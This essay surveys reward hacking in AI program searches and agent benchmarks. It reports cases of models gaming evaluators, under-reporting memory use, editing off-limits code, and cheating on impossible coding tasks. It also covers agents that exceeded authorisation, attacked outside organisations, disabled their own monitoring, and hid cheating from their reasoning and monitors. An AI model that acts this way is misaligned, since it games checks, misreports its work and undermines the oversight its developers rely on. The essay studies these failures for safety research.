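*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaEvolve, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. It describes reward hacking, in which the score rises without real progress, as a frequent failure, but doesn't say how frequent. One user said that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. AlphaEvolve can't change the function that scores its programs, but one user reported a program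 that gave this function a false measurement by returning a new kind of list with its own definition of length. A second AI system checked each experiment for known weaknesses before it started, but new ones still emerged during the runs.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Tao and colleagues (2025) also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes. Some arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked only some points. For example, a function that must be positive can dip below zero between those points. They applied the system to 67 problems, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), and it improved on several of the best known constructions.

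In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve eviction policies for language models. A language model keeps a record of each token, or piece of text, that it has read, and an eviction policy saves memory by choosing which records to discard. They scored each policy by how well the model still answered questions about long texts.

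Two of four 500-iteration searches ended with policies that scored 95.6, against 95.7 for a model that discarded nothing. The scores were suspiciously close, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept. The policies were supposed to discard 88 percent of the records but had discarded none. One edit had removed the step that picked the best records, and the evaluator did not check how many records the policies returned. Once the researchers restored the step, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy from the rest of the project, which obeyed the limit, scored 84.6.

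A later search ran for 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073 its best program scored 90.7, close to the project's best, while staying within the limit. At iteration 1,264 a program that scored 95.6 replaced it. The new program contained a changed version of the code that chose which records to keep, although comments in the starting program marked that code as off-limits. The instructions to the language model didn't mention those markings, and OpenEvolve didn't enforce them.

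*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027), a paper for a conference next April, tested a similar search on caches, which are small stores of frequently used data. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote rules for choosing what to remove when the cache is full. A simulator replayed ten recordings of real storage traffic and compared each rule with removing the oldest item first. Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used per stored item, so that the simulator could tell when the cache was full. Some rules reported 16 bytes but used up to 40, so the simulator let them store more than the cache could hold.

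The paper gives two accounts of this experiment. According to its appendix, all fifty rules under-reported their memory use, which partly explains their measured gains of 3 to 5.1 percent. According to the main text, several did, including the best, and the gains after manual correction were 1.2 to 13.66 percent. If all fifty under-reported, selection can't have favoured them over accurate rules, because there were none. The language model would have made the same mistake every time, and the simulator would not have detected it. If only several did, under-reporting may have helped them get selected.

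When the researchers gave the same model tools for reading and testing the simulator's code, it produced ten rules. None under-reported memory, but four changed counters they were only allowed to read. The researchers don't show that these changes raised the score, so they may have been accidental. Another rule contained a memory error that the tests missed because they never ran that part of the code.

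The researchers also tried a much narrower plan space. An ordinary method picked eight items, and the evolved function only chose which of the eight to remove. This eliminated the violations, but the best function did hardly better than the ordinary method alone. In their final system, the model writes a function in a restricted programming language to rank items, while trusted code manages the memory. This system cut miss ratios, the share of requests that the cache can't serve, by up to half in some settings. So removing unsafe plans from the plan space doesn't have to remove most of the gains.

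### Cases with an actual restriction

Six of these cases involved a limit that people had set. The first four in the table come from Lehman and colleagues. In the second, the experimenters had deliberately disabled a robot arm's gripper. In the third, video game players placed walls around robots to teach them to walk around obstacles.

| Case | Limit | What the limit relied on | What the selected candidates did |
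|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's organisms | No mutant may copy faster than its parent | A separate test of each mutant | Copied less, or not at all, in the test |
| Robot arm | The gripper can't open or close | The disabled gripper staying shut | Hit a box so that it forced the gripper open |
| Game robots | Robots must go around walls | The game engine's physics | Wiggled up the walls |
| GenProg | A cap on processor time | A count that ignored sleeping programs | Slept for ever |
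| Cache rules, Dwivedula and colleagues | A fixed amount of memory | Each rule's own report of its memory use | Reported less than they used |
| Eviction policies, Poudel and colleagues | Discard 88 percent of the records | Each policy's own code | Kept everything |

In each case, the limit relied on something a candidate could influence. This is clearest in the last two cases, where the candidates supplied the report or the code that was supposed to limit them. It is as if the depot's managers learned how much solvent had left only from the program's own summary. The markings in the long search were weaker still, and hardly a safeguard, because no mechanism enforced them.

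The eviction policies also show how much a search can gain by escaping a limit. Policies that escaped it scored 11 points more than the best one known to obey it. Escaping a limit let Ofria's organisms copy themselves faster. Sleeping kept some programs under the cap, but it isn't clear that this helped them pass more tests.

The robot arm could ordinarily grasp a box and even throw it into a basket. Disabling its gripper should have left it able only to push the box clumsily. But the search, which rewarded moving the box to as many places as possible, forced the gripper open and recovered much of the lost ability. In a similar case, a simulator bug disabled an arm's main motor. The arm still reached distant targets by turning its elbow slowly one way and whipping it back, which turned the whole robot. The researchers discovered the bug only because the search took five times as long as usual.

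None of these limits was protecting people from the search, and no inspector was trying to stop it while it ran. The researchers could examine the winners and patch the limit afterwards. Ofria needed two repairs. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms gave up after one repair. Their search first placed every atom at the same point, so they patched their model to rule that out. When the next search found another arrangement that broke the laws of physics, they ended the collaboration.

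### How often this happens

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on specialist mailing lists for stories, received 90, and published 32 in what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The researchers behind the stories checked them, so they are better evidence than hearsay. But nobody counted the runs in which nothing strange happened, so we can't tell from the collection whether one run in three goes wrong or one in ten thousand.

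The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report only the final successful experiments, so most of these surprises are never published. People also find the most obvious failures first. A policy that scores the same as one that discards nothing looks suspicious, but Dwivedula and colleagues had to read the code to find rules that misreported a few bytes.

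Poudel and colleagues describe seven searches of 500 iterations, including the four in which two went wrong, so a rough count is two in seven. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 71 percent. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the searches used different settings and starting programs, and one used a different benchmark.

*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader sample of ordinary use. The researchers ran three program-search systems with two language models on ten computing problems, repeating each experiment three times, for a total of 180 runs of up to 100 iterations. On most problems, the results matched or beat the best human designs, and a typical task took a few hours and cost tens of dollars. Cheng and colleagues warn that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". Such searches produced many useful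 programs, which shows that exploiting the evaluator is far from inevitable, but scores alone don't show how often it happens.

### Whether more search makes it more likely

By the depot's argument, a longer search should escape a costly limit more often, at least until it has found such a plan. Poudel and colleagues' runs fit this pattern. They report no such escape in the five searches of 100 iterations that produced their published policy, two in the seven searches of 500, and one in the only search of 1,500 that finished. Suppose each iteration has the same small chance of producing a policy that escapes the limit, and that the search then keeps it. If two in seven runs of 500 iterations find such a policy, we should expect about 64 percent of runs of 1,500 to find one. Five runs of 100 would all find none about 71 percent of the time.

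But the runs differed in more than length. Only the short ones used a version of the language model that reasons before it answers. Most of the short searches also had to discard only 12 percent of the records. Two more searches of 1,500 iterations stalled before saving any results. The pattern fits the best-of-*n* arithmetic but is a weak test of it.

An evolutionary search builds new candidates from high-scoring earlier ones, so its candidates aren't independent draws either. Once a candidate that escapes a limit scores well, the search copies it more than the others, and its descendants can crowd out programs that stay within the limit. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) therefore add a second AI agent that reads each program and keeps suspected exploits from becoming parents. The search can still generate exploits,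 but it can't build on the ones this agent catches.

Ishibashi and colleagues also compared many quick attempts with fewer, more careful ones at fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Every search had the same budget of 40 million tokens, and the more careful searches scored higher. More capable models were also more likely to produce programs that exploited the evaluator. This supports the idea that better guidance makes such programs easier to find, but it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because a more capable model changes both what the search proposes and how well it solves the problem.

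Other evidence is mixed. Poudel and colleagues recommend reasoning models, which they consider more likely to respect an unenforced limit. In the cache experiment, the model with tools found better rules without under-reporting memory, though it broke a different limit. A capable model may understand an unenforced instruction well enough to follow it, but also understand the evaluator well enough to exploit it. Which effect is larger probably depends on the model and on whether its instructions mention the limit.

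How common a solution is within the plan space can matter as much as the length of the search. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. They expected a well-known design that steers by comparing the two sensors, but many of the robots spun towards the light in loops. The researchers found that spinning designs filled a very large part of the plan space, while the classic design required a delicate balance and filled only a tiny part. Spinning was a legitimate solution, but the same reasoning explains why Feldt's search found the overflow almost immediately. When a large share of candidates exploits an error or escapes a limit, even a narrow search is likely to find one.

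## Compare with AI agents tested or deployed since 2024

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, to work on a task over many steps. In the program searches above, an evaluator kept the best candidates. An agent instead chooses its own next step, usually without scoring a list of alternatives, so it is unclear how closely it resembles a planner.

We can still check the argument's predictions by observing how agents behave. An agent that ranks plans by score should get past a safeguard more often when the safeguard keeps it from succeeding (assumption 1), when the gains have longer to add up (assumption 2), and when there are more attempts or more agents searching for a way around it (assumption 6). Most controlled tests use coding tasks or games, and the safeguard is a rule about how the agent may succeed. Researchers often call breaking the rule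 cheating.

### Tasks that nobody can do within the rules

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made ordinary coding tasks impossible by changing the tests to contradict the written description. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests contradict each other. The instructions told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and report any flawed test, so every pass is cheating. Each version has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 self-contained programming problems.

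Assumption 1 holds here by design, because an agent that follows the rules never passes. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, cheated on 76 percent of the project tasks in the first version and 54 percent in the second, but on only 2.9 percent of the self-contained problems in the first version. Following the rules meant failing in all three cases, so that can't explain the difference. GPT-5 had file-editing tools only on the project tasks, which may explain part of it.

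Zhong and colleagues then varied one feature at a time, using the version with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, self-contained problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions, project tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and call for a person, project tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
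| The same option | o3, another OpenAI model | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one, project tasks | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

The effect of the option to stop is hard to explain if the agents simply ranked plans by score. Stopping earns no pass, so an agent that aimed only to pass would ignore the option. Without the option, the agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns even after finding the flaw, and much of the cheating may have come from having no accepted way to finish. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model.

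Since every task in these tests is impossible, they can't show whether cheating rises as it gets harder to succeed within the rules. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had agents play three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty, with forbidden shortcuts within reach, such as a file containing the answer. Five models played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 runs. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games.

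The argument predicts this pattern, since a harder game leaves less to gain from honest play. But with only ten runs, if an agent cheats in five, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. The harder versions of two games also take more moves, which gives the agent more time to come across a shortcut. The third game, Wordle, is a better test because the researchers made it harder by allowing fewer guesses.

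Zhong and colleagues found the opposite relationship with difficulty. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were easier in their original form. They suggest that an agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat on it. Difficulty can therefore make a shortcut both more useful and harder to find, and the tests measure the combined effect.

OpenAI built a test of whether models go beyond their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0 percent of the time. If both figures are right, a rule that blocks an agent from succeeding doesn't make cheating inevitable, even for a more capable model. However, both figures come from OpenAI, which developed the models.

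In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5. In some runs, the agents exceeded their instructions although they could have completed the task as intended. This counts against the idea that agents break limits only when they have to. A limit can still hinder an agent when the task is possible, if the permitted route is slower or less certain.

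### Longer tasks

Assumption 2 depends on the horizon, but the tests of agents vary task length instead. The horizon and task length can be related, since a longer task gives the agent more honest work to avoid.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature, while hidden tests combined the same features. The gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

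That growth is weak evidence about safeguards, because most of the gap came from unfinished work. Agents typically wrote features that each passed their own tests but failed when combined, and deliberate exploits were rare. The gap was also smaller for stronger models, whereas Zhong and colleagues generally found more cheating by more capable ones. Both results can be true, because an agent that is better at programming leaves less unfinished and may also be better at cheating when honest work can't succeed.

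METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same basic software.

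Every run on several of the long tasks involved some cheating, so discarding the runs with cheating left no data for those tasks. That fits the prediction, but a model is also least likely to complete the longest tasks honestly. To separate length from difficulty, researchers would need cheating rates for long tasks that the model can do within the rules. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate.

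*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, suggests one reason why task length may matter. Attempts to cheat used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Unlike removing the depot's lock, a shortcut that takes less effort than honest work benefits the agent immediately, unless the agent expects to fail or be penalized. If the effort needed for the shortcut grows more slowly than the effort it saves, longer tasks make the shortcut more attractive even if the agent plans no further ahead.

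Researchers audited 20 tasks and found cheating attempts in at least one run of 15 of them, though no exploit earned any reward. The share of runs that involved cheating could be well below three quarters. If each run had a 10 percent chance of a cheating attempt, 13 runs of each task would be enough to produce the same count.

### More attempts and more agents

In tests by Zhong and colleagues, the average cheating rate was 33 percent with one submission and only 38 percent with several. If each submission had an independent 33 percent chance of cheating, ten submissions would bring the rate to 98 percent. So whether an agent cheats seems to depend mostly on the task and the model. Feedback after each failure also helped agents solve ordinary tasks honestly, raising their pass rate from 80 to 83 percent.

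Roth and colleagues had three models play Wordle ten times in a row with memory of earlier games, and ran 20 of these sequences for each model. Agents often played several games before first using a forbidden shortcut, and those that had used one almost always did so again. A constant chance of finding the shortcut in each game would explain the delay. The repetition is consistent with a search that keeps its best plan, but also with an agent that copies its own recent behaviour.

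A wider search finds a shortcut only if the shortcut is within reach. In line with assumption 5, Roth and colleagues found less cheating when the shortcut was harder to find. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from agents brought cheating close to zero, but it also made them worse at the ordinary tasks.

Zhao and colleagues placed their coding agents inside a search loop that selected among whole programs by visible score. More steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings they widened it. In one run, the search found a genuine program that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. It later selected a program that passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Here the loop ranked candidates by score and took the best, as assumption 6 requires, but this is a single case.

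Several agents may search separately or copy one another. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models programs written by a teammate that had learned to cheat in training, then counted how often the models cheated on new tasks. The rates below are for models shown examples from the more influential of two teammates.

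| Model shown the examples | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A thousand agents that copy each other don't perform a thousand independent searches, but one agent's discovery can spread to the rest. In chains where each agent saw only its predecessor's work, honest solutions usually reduced the share of cheating. On tasks that the model rarely solved honestly, cheating continued in several chains after the original cheater had left. This supports the first prediction better than the third, because copying lasted where honest solutions were rare.

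CNA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Without a comparable test using fewer agents, nobody can tell how much the number of agents mattered.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Agents may cheat because training rewarded it. Hu and colleagues trained four models on coding problems with a flawed checker, and all four learned to cheat. To create the teammates in the table, they also gave the models documents describing how the checker worked. Teammates that had only the documents or only the training by reward spread almost no cheating to other models.

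This explanation overlaps with the argument, since training by reward is itself a search for behavior that scores well. Training may have found the shortcut, and the agent may now repeat it without comparing plans. Such an agent could cheat even when cheating gains nothing, which a planner choosing by score would have no reason to do.

More training by reward doesn't always strengthen such tendencies, at least in what a model writes. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 prompts, which covered topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that showed these tendencies was 25 percent before training by reward, rose to 46 percent early in it and ended at 12 percent. The 46 percent figure is the least reliable, because two AI judges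 agreed on only 55 percent of the answers at that point. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Getting past a safeguard presumably earned no reward, so the argument gives little reason to expect a steady rise.

Some agents may misread their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes tests run under "deliberately permissive conditions", in which agents had internet access and some safety filters were turned off. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one possible contributing factor was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen unauthorised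 routes that looked useful. He thinks this may be a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training.

Clearer rules do help, as the effect of strict instructions on GPT-5 shows. But Roth and colleagues found that some cheating continued even when the instructions explicitly forbade it, so misreading the rules can't explain every case. They also raised the stakes, for example by telling agents that their existence depended on winning. This made little difference, and two of the five models cheated less. If an agent weighed a fixed dislike of cheating against the value of winning, higher stakes should have made it cheat more, as long as it believed the threat.

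In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had switched off or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The reports don't suggest that the monitoring prevented either agent from doing its job, so assumption 1 seems to fail. The assumption may still hold for the instructions as the agents understood them, since keeping the monitoring would then have meant doing the task badly. In that case, the explanation would include both the agents' misreading of their instructions and their ranking of plans by score. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model with the 0 percent result in OpenAI's test, so that result evidently doesn't carry over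 to every routine task.

The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI also considers "benign" over-persistence a possible explanation. On this view, the agent keeps trying to finish the task when it should stop or ask, but isn't trying to avoid oversight. The results of giving OpenAI's models an option to stop in *ImpossibleBench* fit this account well. OpenAI said of the October cases, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

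Agents may also imitate people. Language models learn from text that includes many stories of people bending rules and a good deal of fiction about machines that resist control. This could explain some of the answers that Alparslan and colleagues scored, because their prompts asked about such situations. It is easier to test whether an agent copies examples in front of it, and Hu and colleagues found that this varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 almost never copied examples of cheating, but a capable model might ignore them and still find shortcuts of its own.

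### Observations that could separate them

An agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it chose. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30 percent of the cheating in two of the models that Hu and colleagues trained, and nearly all of it in the other two. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested also missed cheating, catching 86 to 89 percent of it on self-contained problems but only 42 to 65 percent on project tasks. Researchers therefore have to change the conditions and see how the agent responds.

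| Change, with everything else the same | If the agent ranks plans by score | If another explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Add an option to stop that earns no points | Cheating stays the same | Cheating falls under over-persistence |
| State the rule more clearly, with the same reward | Cheating stays the same, unless the rule itself affects the score | Cheating falls under misreading |
| Install two safeguards, only one of which lowers the score | The agent gets past only the costly one | A habit or misreading could affect either |
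| Have the agent compare more plans before acting | Cheating rises if shortcuts are rare among the plans but score well | A habit changes little |

The first two tests exist, and GPT-5's results favour the alternatives. But these results come from one family of coding tasks, and a trained model may give some weight to rules and reporting problems, so its score may include more than passing.

None of these studies ran the third or fourth test. The fourth would test the argument most directly. To run it, researchers would need to hold the model, task and instructions fixed, have the agent write 1, 10 or 100 plans, and record how often the top-ranked plan gets past the safeguard. They could also ask people who haven't seen the ranking to label the plans, which would show whether shortcuts were already common among the first few. Zhong and colleagues varied the number of submissions, but each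 failure also gave the agent new information and may have made it less patient.

A test that keeps the task the same but varies how long the agent collects points is also missing. It would be like scoring the depot's program over five days or a hundred. If habit or misreading caused the behaviour, a longer scoring period shouldn't change it much. If the agent compared plans, it should get past the safeguard only when the scoring period is longer than the break-even horizon.
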